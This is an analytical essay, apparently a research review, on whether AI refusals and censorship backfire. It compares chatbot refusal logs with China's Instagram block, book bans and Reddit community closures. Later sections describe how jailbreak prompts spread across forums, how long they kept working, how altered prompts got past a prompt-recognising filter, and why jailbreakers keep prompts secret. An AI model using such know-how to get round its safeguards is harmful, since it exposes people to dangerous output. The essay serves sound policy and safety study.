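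About six in every hundred follow-up prompts were probably resends that got an answer (17 percent times 36 percent). The estimate is rough because the two percentages average over users differently. Still, the refusals were unreliable, since some users got an answer without changing their wording.

### Why retries alone are not a backfire

Refusals can reduce access even if some people get around them. Suppose 100 people each ask for a story that they would all get from a model without safeguards. If the model refuses them all and each person resends the prompt once, with a 36 percent chance of success, about 36 get the story. If they all kept trying until they succeeded, the total would return to 100, and the refusals would have wasted people's time without increasing access.

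A refusal could backfire by making a user more interested in a subject because it is off limits. It could also lead the user to learn a trick that works on other requests, much as people who learned to use a VPN after a sudden block in China could then open other blocked sites. The user could also teach the trick to someone else.

The story trees offer a little evidence on the first possibility. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, the explicit trees were 1.78 times as large. If this were mainly because refusals made people try harder, the difference should have disappeared in trees without refusals. But when Deshmukh and colleagues compared only those trees, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. They take this as a sign that users had a sustained interest in the subject rather than being stuck in a loop of refusals.

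Excluding every tree with a refusal removes a disproportionate number of large trees, even if refusals have no effect on anyone's behaviour, because a user who sends fifty prompts has many more chances to be refused than a user who sends two. The gap between 1.78 and 1.54 therefore can't be treated as the effect of refusals.

The figures on resending have a similar weakness. Comparing people with themselves controls for differences between users, but not for differences between their requests. People who received nothing would also be expected to ask again more often than people who received a story, because they still want what they asked for. That isn't evidence that they want it more. Testing whether refusal increases demand would take an experiment in which a provider refused a random selection of borderline requests and followed the users for several weeks. If users who met more refusals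 went on to ask for more forbidden material, including on new subjects, that would be good evidence of backfire.

The logs also can't show whether users passed anything on. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical prompts coming from different internet addresses. People may have copied some of these from a forum or chat group, but the researchers thought it more likely that one person was using several networks or a VPN, so they merged such addresses and treated them as one user. That is sensible for studying how individuals revise their prompts, but if two strangers had shared a prompt, the merged data would show them as one persistent user, with no sign that the prompt had spread.

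These users are also not typical. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that they may be more technically skilled than most people and keener to hide their identities when they ask for disallowed material. The collection covers old models, from GPT-3.5 to o1-mini, and current models might differ in how consistently they refuse a repeated request. People who want erotic stories may also behave differently from people who want malicious code. Someone asking for a story may enjoy trying again, while a criminal has reason to avoid a service that publishes its users' conversations.

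### Arriving with a jailbreak

Deshmukh and colleagues found that in trees with more than one prompt, the first jailbreak was in the opening prompt 83.1 percent of the time. They labelled a prompt as a jailbreak if it included instructions meant to override the model's restrictions. If refusals provoked people into jailbreaking, one would expect users to start with a plain request and try a jailbreak only after a refusal. They conclude that people usually plan to jailbreak from the outset rather than in reaction to a refusal.

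The way they built the trees may exaggerate this figure. They grouped prompts by comparing the first 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. If someone made a plain request, was refused, and then pasted a long jailbreak in front of the same request, most of those 300 tokens would change. The two prompts would probably end up in separate trees, and the jailbreak would appear to be an opening prompt even though it was a response to the refusal.

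The jailbreak labels are also imperfect. A language model assigned them, along with five other kinds of label for the parts of a prompt. When Deshmukh and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the model's precision averaged 0.72 across the six kinds, meaning that on average more than a quarter of the labels it assigned did not match the human judgement. They don't give a separate figure for jailbreaks.

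Even if 83.1 percent is accurate, an opening prompt isn't necessarily a person's first experience of the model. A user may have met a dozen refusals the previous week, given up on asking plainly and started every new story with a jailbreak from then on. In that case the jailbreak is a delayed reaction to refusals, and the tree would not show it. The finding counts against the idea that most users turn to jailbreaks as an immediate reaction to a refusal. It is weaker evidence on whether refusals drive people to jailbreaks over a longer period.

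Most story writers seem to manage without jailbreaks. About 7 percent of the prompt edits that Deshmukh and colleagues classified involved a jailbreak, and a few very active users can account for a large share of such a total.

If most people who arrive with a prepared jailbreak found it rather than wrote it themselves, an individual refusal has little influence on how many people attempt one. The supply of ready-made prompts and how easily new users can find them would matter much more.

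### Moving to another model

A user can also take the request elsewhere. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused to continue. Gemini offered some guidance, though it couldn't go as deep as the user wanted. This single case shows that users sometimes switch, but not how often, and this user wanted support rather than harmful material.

The drop in willingness to use a chatbot again in *Let Them Down Easy!* suggests that people might quite often leave a chatbot after a refusal, at least if they do as they say. But the participants rated four invented chatbots they had no reason to be attached to. Real users have saved conversations, subscriptions and habits, and many only occasionally ask for something a chatbot will refuse.

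The more often people switch to another chatbot and get an answer there, the less a refusal prevents. If 30 out of every 100 people who are refused try a second chatbot, and it refuses half of them, 15 get what they wanted. The first chatbot's records would still show 100 successful refusals. As with resending, access is still lower than if the first chatbot had answered all 100, as long as each person wants only one answer and the second chatbot's answer reveals no more than the first's would have.

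Open-weight models altered to refuse less could change that calculation. A person who switches to another hosted chatbot will still be refused when they ask for something forbidden, but one who switches to an altered model on their own computer will face no further refusals. Someone who would have asked a hosted chatbot one borderline question could end up with a tool that answers hundreds. A refusal could therefore increase both access and use, even if very few people responded by downloading a model.

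A large number of downloads of altered models would not by itself show that refusals had caused the demand. Some people download them to keep their conversations private, and others because they are tired of models that refuse innocent questions. The number of downloads also may not match the number of users, because one person may download the same file several times and a single copy on a public website can serve thousands of people who never download anything.

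A better test would compare downloads of altered models with downloads of the original versions after a popular hosted chatbot suddenly becomes stricter. If downloads of the altered models rose faster, refusals would be a likely cause, because a general increase in interest in open models should affect both. The extra downloads would show only that more people had access. Whether they used it for harm would depend on who they were, and judging by the frustrated users in *Let Them Down Easy!*, many might have had an innocent question.

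## Field studies of blocked sites, banned books and closed communities

A similar test took place in China in 2014, with a photo-sharing app rather than a chatbot. The government blocked Instagram on 29 September, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to test their argument that sudden censorship can push people into learning how to evade it.

### Losing Instagram overnight

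After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from the mainland had to use a VPN, so Hobbs and Roberts used location-tagged posts to count the people who still got through. In their sample, an average of 6,368 people a day posted from mainland China before the block and 3,376 afterwards, a fall of 47 percent. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments than those who left, which suggests that people made the effort to get around the block if the app mattered to them.

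Many people who stayed on Instagram seem to have needed a VPN for the first time. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth in one day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got around the Firewall to keep using Instagram, though the estimate depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their posts.

On the day Instagram was blocked, people in mainland China also created new Twitter accounts at more than seven times the usual rate, even though the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, since people who install a VPN to reach one blocked site can use it to reach the others. It differs from the Streisand effect because fewer people used Instagram itself, but more could reach material that had been off limits for years.

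The evidence that the Instagram block caused the increase in mainland Twitter use is fairly convincing. Mainlanders might instead have joined Twitter to follow the protests, since a crisis can have that effect, as Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found during the pandemic. But the protests had begun three days before the block without any significant increase in mainland Twitter use, and Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, where the site was open and the protests were taking place.

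The size of the effect is less certain. Hobbs and Roberts assume that only 2 or 3 percent of Instagram users tag their posts, and if those people are keener on the app than everyone else, the 53 percent figure is too high. The app rankings don't have this problem, but they give only the order of the apps, not the number of downloads.

Most of the new Twitter users did not go there for politics. Nearly 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Only 1 percent of their first ten tweets mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3 percent for established users, although the gap had mostly closed by their second day. By 1 November, the Chinese-language Twitter accounts in the study had 33,750 more followers than their earlier growth predicted. Even if each was a different person, they would make up less than half a percent of the 8 million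 or more people who had got around the Firewall. The study can't have captured everything people read, but access clearly increased much more than the political use it could detect.

### Search spikes in Pakistan and Turkey

Governments usually block material that is already attracting attention, so a before-and-after count is unreliable here too. Hobbs and Roberts could use Hong Kong as a comparison. In *Resistance Censorship is Futile*, Nabi (2014) argued that blocks in Pakistan and Turkey failed to keep people off YouTube and made the forbidden material more popular, but he had no such comparison.

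Nabi's own YouTube rankings for Pakistan and Turkey don't support the claim that blocking made no difference. YouTube was the fourth most visited website in Pakistan in September 2011. The government blocked it a year later, and it had fallen to ninth place by May 2013 and eleventh by July 2014. Nabi treats this as evidence that the block had no effect, because YouTube stayed among the top eleven sites. In Turkey, YouTube ranked eighth in 2009 and fifth in early 2010, during a block that lasted thirty months, then third in 2011 after the block had ended. The website's general growth could explain some of that rise.

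The evidence that blocks made material more popular is a little better. In February 2008, Pakistan blocked YouTube over a trailer, uploaded the month before, for the controversial film *Fitna*. Google searches for the title in Pakistan spiked after the block. But several other countries also blocked YouTube over the film, so it was already causing an international row, and Nabi doesn't compare Pakistan with a country that left YouTube open. For two later Pakistani cases, he acknowledges that his data can't show whether the censorship caused the popularity or the reverse.

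His most suggestive example is a recording in which the Turkish prime minister allegedly discussed building permits with a businessman. It appeared on YouTube in February 2014, but its daily views peaked only in March, after the government had blocked the site. This is the only video for which he could get viewing figures. It was also one of a series of leaks in the growing corruption scandal that prompted the block, so interest in it might well have peaked in March anyway.

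### Free access that students left unused

The Instagram block took away a service people were already using. Most censorship in China is much older, and younger people may never have read the websites it blocks. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether such people would read blocked news if they could.

In a field experiment that began in 2015, randomly chosen university students in Beijing received free tools for getting around China's Great Firewall for 18 months, while a control group stayed under normal censorship. The working paper reports 1,800 students. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published version by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports about 1,400, two-thirds of whom received the tools.

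Nearly half of the students who got the tools never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. According to the Stanford summary, fewer than 5 percent of students who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news. Removing almost all the barriers to access changed very little for these students.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news during the first four months. They sent newsletters introducing the sites, then ran current-events quizzes with small cash prizes. These students' average time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese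 media hardly covered, encouraged students spent about nine minutes on the *New York Times*, while students given only access spent two, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

The students had apparently underestimated how much they would value uncensored news. Fear of the government is a less likely explanation for their initial lack of interest, since those who had been encouraged kept reading without being paid. Yang, who grew up in China, thinks that years of blocking gave people an alternative internet that suits many of them well enough. If so, the censorship itself partly caused the low demand, and the fact that students ignored a way around the Firewall does not show that it makes no difference.

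Random assignment makes this the strongest study of access in this section, but it measures what happens when a few people gain access while everyone around them stays behind the Firewall. Students might read more foreign news if all their friends could discuss it. Chen and Yang found some sign of this among roommates. When a student who browsed foreign news knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In their simulations, this effect was too small to inform the wider student population if students received only the tools, but the news would reach nearly all of them if every student also received the encouragement. Censorship that looks secure because people aren't interested could therefore fail quite quickly once they learn what they are missing.

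### Banned books

People have long claimed that banning a book increases its sales. An 1877 note, *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, reported that a book in England had sold 500 copies before a prosecution and 125,000 since.

Recent bans in American schools and public libraries provide a much larger sample than one famous book. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, obtained library lending records from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022. They focused on 25 titles that schools or libraries had banned more than five times each. They compared lending of these titles with lending of 349 books on other subjects that had been about as popular with borrowers before the bans. The comparison ran from four months before a title's first ban to six months after it.

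Borrowing of the 25 banned books rose by 12 percent relative to the comparison books. The two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, and the result was much the same when Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared the banned books with others on the same subjects. The increase disappeared when they replaced the real ban dates with random dates from early 2021, as it should if the bans were responsible. The banned books also rose in Amazon's sales rankings, and George Mason University's *Book bans are not what they seem* (2025) reports that they probably sold an extra 90 to 360 copies a month there.

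However, these 25 books were part of a sample of 468. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found no clear change in borrowing for the other 443. Borrowing across the whole sample rose by an average of only 1.6 percent, a result at the edge of statistical significance. The 25 books got far more coverage in newspapers and on Twitter, partly because many of the others appeared only in bans that removed eight or more books at once.

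The way they chose the 25 titles may also exaggerate the effect. They selected the books by how many bans each had accumulated by mid-2022, but measured borrowing from the first ban. If publicity after a first ban made some books more popular and also led more school boards to object to them, those books would be more likely to end up among the 25 than books whose first ban went unnoticed. In that case, the 12 percent would still describe what happened to the most frequently banned books, but a school board considering a first ban should expect a smaller increase.

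The increase came entirely from books by less experienced authors, which were borrowed about 25 percent more often. Borrowing of books by better-known authors did not change. This suggests that the bans increased borrowing mainly by publicizing the books, since publicity adds little for authors who are already well known. If readers had been protesting against censorship, they would probably have borrowed more books by well-known authors too.

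Borrowing also rose by about 11 percent in states without bans. Readers there could still borrow the books, since a ban in one school district doesn't remove a book from libraries elsewhere. In terms of the earlier formula, the barrier stopped almost none of the people the publicity reached, so even a few new readers increased the total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that their results don't show what a national ban would do.

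Their records are also too coarse to show what happened in the schools and libraries that removed the books. A school board may want only to keep a book away from the children in its own schools, and it could succeed while the book gains readers elsewhere. Children in other places may have read more of the banned books, since borrowers under 18 in Seattle took out more of them after bans began in other states. A campaign to keep such books from American children in general may therefore have backfired even if individual school boards succeeded.

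*Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) examined bans from the 2021–2022 school year. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* reports that the researchers found little effect on interest in the books at the state or national level, as measured by Google searches and book sales. Katie Spoon, one of them, told the University of Colorado Boulder that she doubted many people knew about the bans, since they weren't reading the books to begin with.

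The two findings can be partly reconciled. If about one banned book in twenty gains 12 percent and the rest gain almost nothing, a study of all banned books will find very little effect. The findings would still differ on whether a typical book ban has a small positive effect or none, but in either case any Streisand effect is too small to matter.

### Communities that Reddit closed

Unlike a book, a community can change when some of its members leave. Closing a community may shrink it but make the members who regroup elsewhere more extreme, so counting members is not enough to show whether harm has fallen.

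The discussion site Reddit has closed many communities that broke its rules. In 2015 it banned FatPeopleHate, which mocked fat people, and CoonTown, a racist community. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) reviews the research on what followed. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that many of the members left Reddit, and that those who stayed used much less hate speech. This is good evidence that the bans helped Reddit, but it doesn't show what the people who left did on other sites, and they may have been the most committed members.

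Reddit can also quarantine a community, which keeps it open but puts a warning in front of it and makes it harder to find. Ahmed reports that quarantines greatly reduced the number of new members but changed existing members' behaviour very little, which is what one would expect from added friction.

Two other communities, The_Donald and Incels, moved to their own websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that fewer people took part after the move, but that by some measures the content became more extreme. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of each change. If two-thirds of the members leave, the rest would each have to do three times as much harm to cancel the benefit. It also depends on who sees the material. An insult on a separate website reaches fewer of its targets than one on Reddit, but a group planning violence might be more dangerous where no outsider is watching.

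Many banned users went to Voat, a copy of Reddit with very little moderation. Ahmed counted posts and comments in the matching Voat communities for 90 days before and after three Reddit bans, and used a hand-checked sample to estimate how many discussed the ban, censorship or moving between sites.

| Reddit community | Date of ban | Voat activity before | Voat activity after | Share about the ban or censorship, before | Share after |
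|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate | June 2015 | 180 | 46,750 | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| GreatAwakening | September 2018 | 3,727 | 36,051 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| CringeAnarchy | April 2019 | 369 | 2,048 | 14.0% | 4.3% |

The increases are enormous, but they don't show that the bans backfired. Voat was a small site, so even a small fraction of a large Reddit community would have produced a huge percentage increase there. Measuring the overall effect would require comparing what Voat gained with what Reddit lost, and Ahmed's figures cover only Voat. Ahmed also doesn't match accounts across the two sites, so some of the activity may have come from people who were never members of the banned communities. For CringeAnarchy, activity on Voat started to rise just before the ban.

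FatPeopleHate's complaints about the ban rose from about 20 posts and comments (11 percent of 180) to about 700 (1.5 percent of 46,750), even though their share of all posts and comments fell. Most of the activity seems to have been the same kind of posting the community had done on Reddit, which is worse for a moderator than a short burst of protest.

Monti and colleagues, whose work Ahmed also reviews, found that only part of FatPeopleHate and GreatAwakening moved to Voat after Reddit banned them. GreatAwakening, which promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory, was more resilient, and its members were more likely to rebuild their old connections. They may have been more committed, but they also had a more established site to move to. When Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, Voat was tiny and the new arrivals crashed its servers. By the time Reddit banned GreatAwakening in 2018, Voat was larger and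 already had several QAnon communities.

The newcomers also affected Voat users who had nothing to do with the bans. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six Voat communities about ordinary subjects such as games, technology and funny pictures. The number of active users peaked at 11,267 in July 2015, just after the FatPeopleHate ban, then fell to between 2,000 and 3,000, so most of the migration was short-lived. But the average toxicity of what people wrote, scored by a program trained to detect hateful language, doubled over the following years.

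Newcomers made up 60 to 80 percent of active users in the Voat communities in most periods, but usually fewer than 5 percent of them became central members. They changed the communities by outnumbering existing users rather than by taking over their leading positions. But Tomašević and colleagues counted anyone who arrived after a ban as a newcomer, including people who had found Voat on their own. Voat also advertised its lack of moderation, so it might have become more toxic even without an influx from Reddit. The study compared the Voat communities with their Reddit equivalents, but this can't rule out that possibility because Reddit moderated its communities. Testing it would require a second unmoderated site that received no banned users.

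### What separates the two sets of results

Some of these restrictions increased access and others reduced it. The difference might depend on how suddenly the restriction came, how many people noticed it, how much they already wanted the material, and how easily they could get it elsewhere.

| Restriction | Sudden? | Who noticed | Demand beforehand | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
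| Instagram block | Yes | Every user | High | A VPN | Half stopped using Instagram, but access to other blocked sites rose |
| 25 most frequently banned books | Yes | A national audience | Mostly low | Other libraries and shops | Borrowing rose by 12% |
| Other banned books | Yes | Few people outside the area | Mostly low | Other libraries and shops | No clear change |
| Foreign news in China | No, years old | Only some of the public | Low | A VPN, free in the experiment | Few students read it until encouraged |
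| FatPeopleHate ban | Yes | Every member | High | Voat, then small and unreliable | Partial migration |

The rows differ in many ways at once, so comparing them is a weak test of any single condition. Comparisons within one study are better evidence. Chen and Yang gave two groups of students the same tools for getting past the block and encouraged only one group to read foreign news. They chose the groups at random, so the encouragement must have caused the difference in reading. Most students with the tools didn't read foreign news until they were encouraged to.

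There is also fairly good evidence that publicity helps banned books gain readers. The 25 most frequently banned books and the other 443 faced similar restrictions, and readers could get books from both groups elsewhere, but only the 25, which were well publicised, clearly gained readers. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the books themselves also differed. Books by well-known authors showed no increase, which suggests that publicity matters most when people learn something new from it.

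The evidence on suddenness is harder to interpret because the Instagram block was not only sudden but also obvious to everyone affected, and it took away something they used every day. Hobbs and Roberts had no gradual block of an equally popular app to compare it with. Suddenness probably matters because it leaves people with a habit and no time to find a domestic substitute. If so, a sudden block on something nobody uses should have very little effect.

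How hard an alternative is to reach affects how many people continue, since half of Instagram's users stopped using it when they needed a VPN. But easier access doesn't help people who aren't looking for the alternative, as the students in Beijing showed. The two Reddit communities that moved to Voat are weaker evidence, because the one with the better destination may also have had more committed members.

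### Which conditions hold for AI outputs

A chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a weapon rarely interrupts a habit or attracts notice, and it doesn't give the public a title to look for. In these ways, an ordinary refusal is much more like an obscure book ban than like the Instagram block, so there is little reason to expect it to backfire.

The Instagram study suggests that if a provider suddenly removed something people already used, such as explicit stories, some of the keenest users would go to the trouble of installing an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. Many would probably keep writing stories, just as most new Twitter users followed celebrities, but they would also have access to more dangerous material, and a small minority might use it.

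Demand varies widely between kinds of output. Many people in the chat logs that Deshmukh and colleagues studied arrived wanting sexual stories, so a block on those stories would face strong existing demand. Demand for most dangerous technical information is low, and Chen and Yang's Beijing experiment suggests that ignorance may be part of the reason. A widely reported demonstration that a chatbot can produce something useful to criminals might have the same effect as the experiment's newsletters, by showing people that the material is worth having and where to find it. The experiment involved news, though, which people can want without any criminal purpose, so its result may not apply to dangerous technical information.

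Switching to another company's chatbot takes less effort than installing a VPN, but the second chatbot may refuse too. An altered model run at home takes more effort to set up, and its answers may be worse, since a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer is usually less capable than the one that refused. By contrast, Instagram was the same through a VPN, and a banned book is the same in the next town's library. The possible loss of quality should make people less willing to switch to a model run at home for difficult technical questions than for stories, where a somewhat weaker model may be good enough.

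Communities that share jailbreaks, such as the ChatGPT jailbreak forum that Reddit banned, meet more of the conditions under which suppression backfires than individual users do. Every member notices when the forum closes, most already want what it offered, and they can repost a working prompt intact on another site.

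## How jailbreak prompts circulate and what removing them does

In 2023, jailbreak prompts usually took weeks to spread from one kind of site to another, and most did not spread widely. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers, and websites that collect prompts. Users had marked 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks.

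### From forums to websites

To track how jailbreaks spread, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of prompts and grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days from the first version to the last. The larger families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

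Shen and colleagues think people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest, but their tests suggest this explains only a small part of why some families of prompts last longer than others. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, prompts from the 11 largest families got answers to 69 percent of a set of forbidden questions, while a sample from the smaller families got answers to 64 percent. Many obscure prompts therefore worked about as well as famous ones. Family size itself also accounts for some of the difference in lifespan, because a family with forty versions has more chances than a family with two to turn up somewhere new or on a later date.

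Most families of jailbreak prompts started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest of the large families appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants began appearing on other Reddit forums and Discord servers about a month later. One of the websites was JailbreakChat, whose creator gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums. Visitors could add their own prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked (Fortune, 2023).

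Until September 2023, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found came mainly from Reddit and Discord. From then on, over 75 percent came from websites, although nobody had banned the forums. People who share jailbreaks evidently change sites for reasons other than bans, so a ban doesn't necessarily cause the move that follows it.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 79 percent did so only once. But 28 accounts posted them for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each, or about 250 in total. A takedown that discouraged every casual poster but none of these 28 would leave a good part of the supply in place.

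### How long a jailbreak keeps working

The longest-lived family lasted 280 days, from 8 February to 15 November 2023, counting from the first version that Shen and colleagues found to the last. Because people may go on posting prompts that no longer work, the researchers also tested the prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each model version answered.

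| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Prompts from the 11 largest families | Prompts from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

The model answered many questions without a jailbreak because the set included requests for things like legal and financial advice, which OpenAI's rules forbade but the model often gave.

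By June, some of these families had been public for five months and still worked almost as well as before. Most of them stopped working with the November version. It refused even a simple sum if the request came with one of the old prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. On average, using a saved jailbreak now worked much less well than just asking the question.

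The safeguard was easier to get around than those figures suggest. Altered copies of the most effective prompts succeeded up to 86 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the originals. OpenAI seems to have been better at blocking particular prompts than at fixing the underlying flaw.

In the earlier user-days example, publicity reduced total access only if a patch came within days, and these prompts lasted for months. Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions of the model, so they would have missed any smaller changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT between releases. Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that publicity quickly made jailbreaks stop working in 2023.

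A developer can now react faster, partly because retraining a filter takes far fewer resources than retraining a whole model. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how well a filter keeps up as the popular jailbreaks change. They recovered 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat from February to December 2023 and followed the votes on 76 prompts. Users could change their votes at any time, so a prompt that stopped working could lose its lead.

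Different prompts dominated at different times, but the rise and fall that Piet and colleagues plotted comes partly from a simulation. Because they didn't know which prompts people had used each day, they drew ten a day at random, favouring those with the most votes to imitate novices and those gaining votes fastest to imitate experienced users. According to Shen and colleagues, the site stopped updating after May, so later changes in the votes may reflect people reassessing old prompts more than discovering new ones.

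Piet and colleagues combined these draws with jailbreaks from other sites and with ordinary requests, then trained a detector on the first month of data. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. A detector that retrained itself every week, using its own earlier judgements as examples, missed 0.3 percent over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary requests. It did as well as a detector for which people had labelled every new example.

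The weekly retraining worked because each new jailbreak resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to recognise it. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) supports the idea that public jailbreaks change slowly. It found that jailbreak attempts in real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities dedicated to jailbreaking, and that toxic replies had become less common over time. However, complexity doesn't measure effectiveness. Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was designing prompts to evade their detector, so a developer should expect worse results against people who do.

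More recent public jailbreaks seem to be fairly weak. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 distinct attacks from online communities between January and May 2025. Of these, 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from GitHub and 8 percent from security forums. They tried each attack in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Only 2.0 percent of the attempts produced clearly harmful content, ranging from 0.6 percent for the most resistant model to 4.1 percent for the least resistant. Another 45 percent got an ambiguous or partial answer.

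A user who keeps trying different prompts could do better than 2 percent. Across 71 forms of each attack, that rate averages 1.4 successes per attack on each model, though most of the successes may have come from a few good prompts. Some of the alterations may also have spoiled prompts that worked in their original form. The 2 percent figure can't be compared with the 69 percent from 2023 to measure progress, because the two figures are based on different questions and definitions of success.

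### Why some people keep jailbreaks secret

One family of jailbreak prompts in the 2023 data took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. Shen and colleagues found comments on Discord in which users asked each other not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

People who depend on a jailbreak have good reason to keep it private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Every additional user makes that discovery more likely, and a user who already has the prompt gains only thanks or status from sharing it.

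It is less clear that secrecy worked for the Discord users. Their family lasted 159 days, and its last version appeared about 17 days after the family reached Reddit. The version of GPT-3.5 that broke most jailbreaks can't explain why the family ended so soon after exposure, because it came two months later. Three other families lasted more than 270 days, including the earliest one, which began on an open Reddit forum. The Discord family might have ended even sooner if it had been public from the start, but the data don't show this.

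The November update also weakened most of the lesser-known jailbreaks. Success rates fell to 16 percent for the smaller families, not far above the 10 percent for the large ones. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80 percent of the time, and none from the large families did. OpenAI may not have noticed those three, but Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts from smaller families and only 55 from large ones, so the smaller families had more chances to include one that still worked.

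The incentive to keep jailbreaks secret has probably grown since then, because new ones take longer to find. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that his team could still jailbreak every leading system, but that the time needed on some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaking a model to answer requests about biological weapons took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Someone who spent a working day finding a jailbreak has much more to lose by posting it than someone who can replace it in 10 minutes.

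If people respond to these incentives, public forums should mostly contain jailbreaks that are easy to replace, and the most dangerous ones should be missing. Gasmi and colleagues scored each attack in their collection from 0 to 100 for risk. None scored above 47, and they conclude that severe threats are rare in community forums. They looked at places that an outsider could join, so the result is equally consistent with severe jailbreaks being rare everywhere and with people not posting the ones they have.

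Some people try to sell jailbreaks, so they have to advertise them without revealing them. In June 2026, a *Flash Report* from the security company ZeroFox described alleged jailbreaks for current models being offered on the messaging service Telegram and discussed on dark-web forums. ZeroFox sells protection against such threats, and some of the sellers may have had nothing that worked. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Emma Stevens, a researcher at another security company, recalls that the prompts criminals used to share were largely unverified and often failed.

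Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks people keep to themselves, because researchers can't sample prompts that stay secret. The Discord family is in the data only because its members either failed to contain it or gave researchers access.

### Reddit closes its jailbreak forum

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had over 229,000 members, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, up from about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues studied it two years earlier.

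According to a notice on the forum's old page, the forum had broken Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb describes as the rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The notice included no further explanation, so it is unclear which posts broke the rule. The choice of rule is surprising because the forum's members were attacking other companies' chatbots rather than Reddit. Some users guessed that the prompts might have interfered with Reddit's agreements to supply data to AI companies such as OpenAI, but the notice doesn't confirm this.

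At about the same time, users noticed that the social network X had changed its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking and similar methods of overriding safety controls from 15 January 2026. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb wrote that the two changes looked like a coordinated effort by the platforms, but its only evidence was their timing and the fact that GitHub was also removing jailbreak material.

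Reddit removed a meeting place, which is closer to what Roberts calls friction, while X threatened individuals, which is closer to what she calls fear. Some well-known jailbreakers post on X, and they might stop to protect their accounts. Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the monitoring group Open Measures, told IT Brew for its article *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* that X works as a gateway, because posts there often link to Discord servers where people develop new techniques. He called this a subjective impression. If he is right, a rule that scared a few prominent jailbreakers out of posting could make those servers harder for newcomers to find.

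Such a rule does not change the model. In July 2026, six months after X's terms took effect, researchers at the security company Mindgard showed that a simple prompt could make Grok, the chatbot built into X, produce graphic sexual and violent images. The same prompt had already worked on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Publicity about a jailbreak for one company's model can therefore give users of another company's model a prompt that works, unless both companies patch it.

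### Where the members went

Within hours of the Reddit ban, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling up Discord servers, but it gave no numbers. It also reported that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. Nobody seems to have published figures on where the members went or how many stopped.

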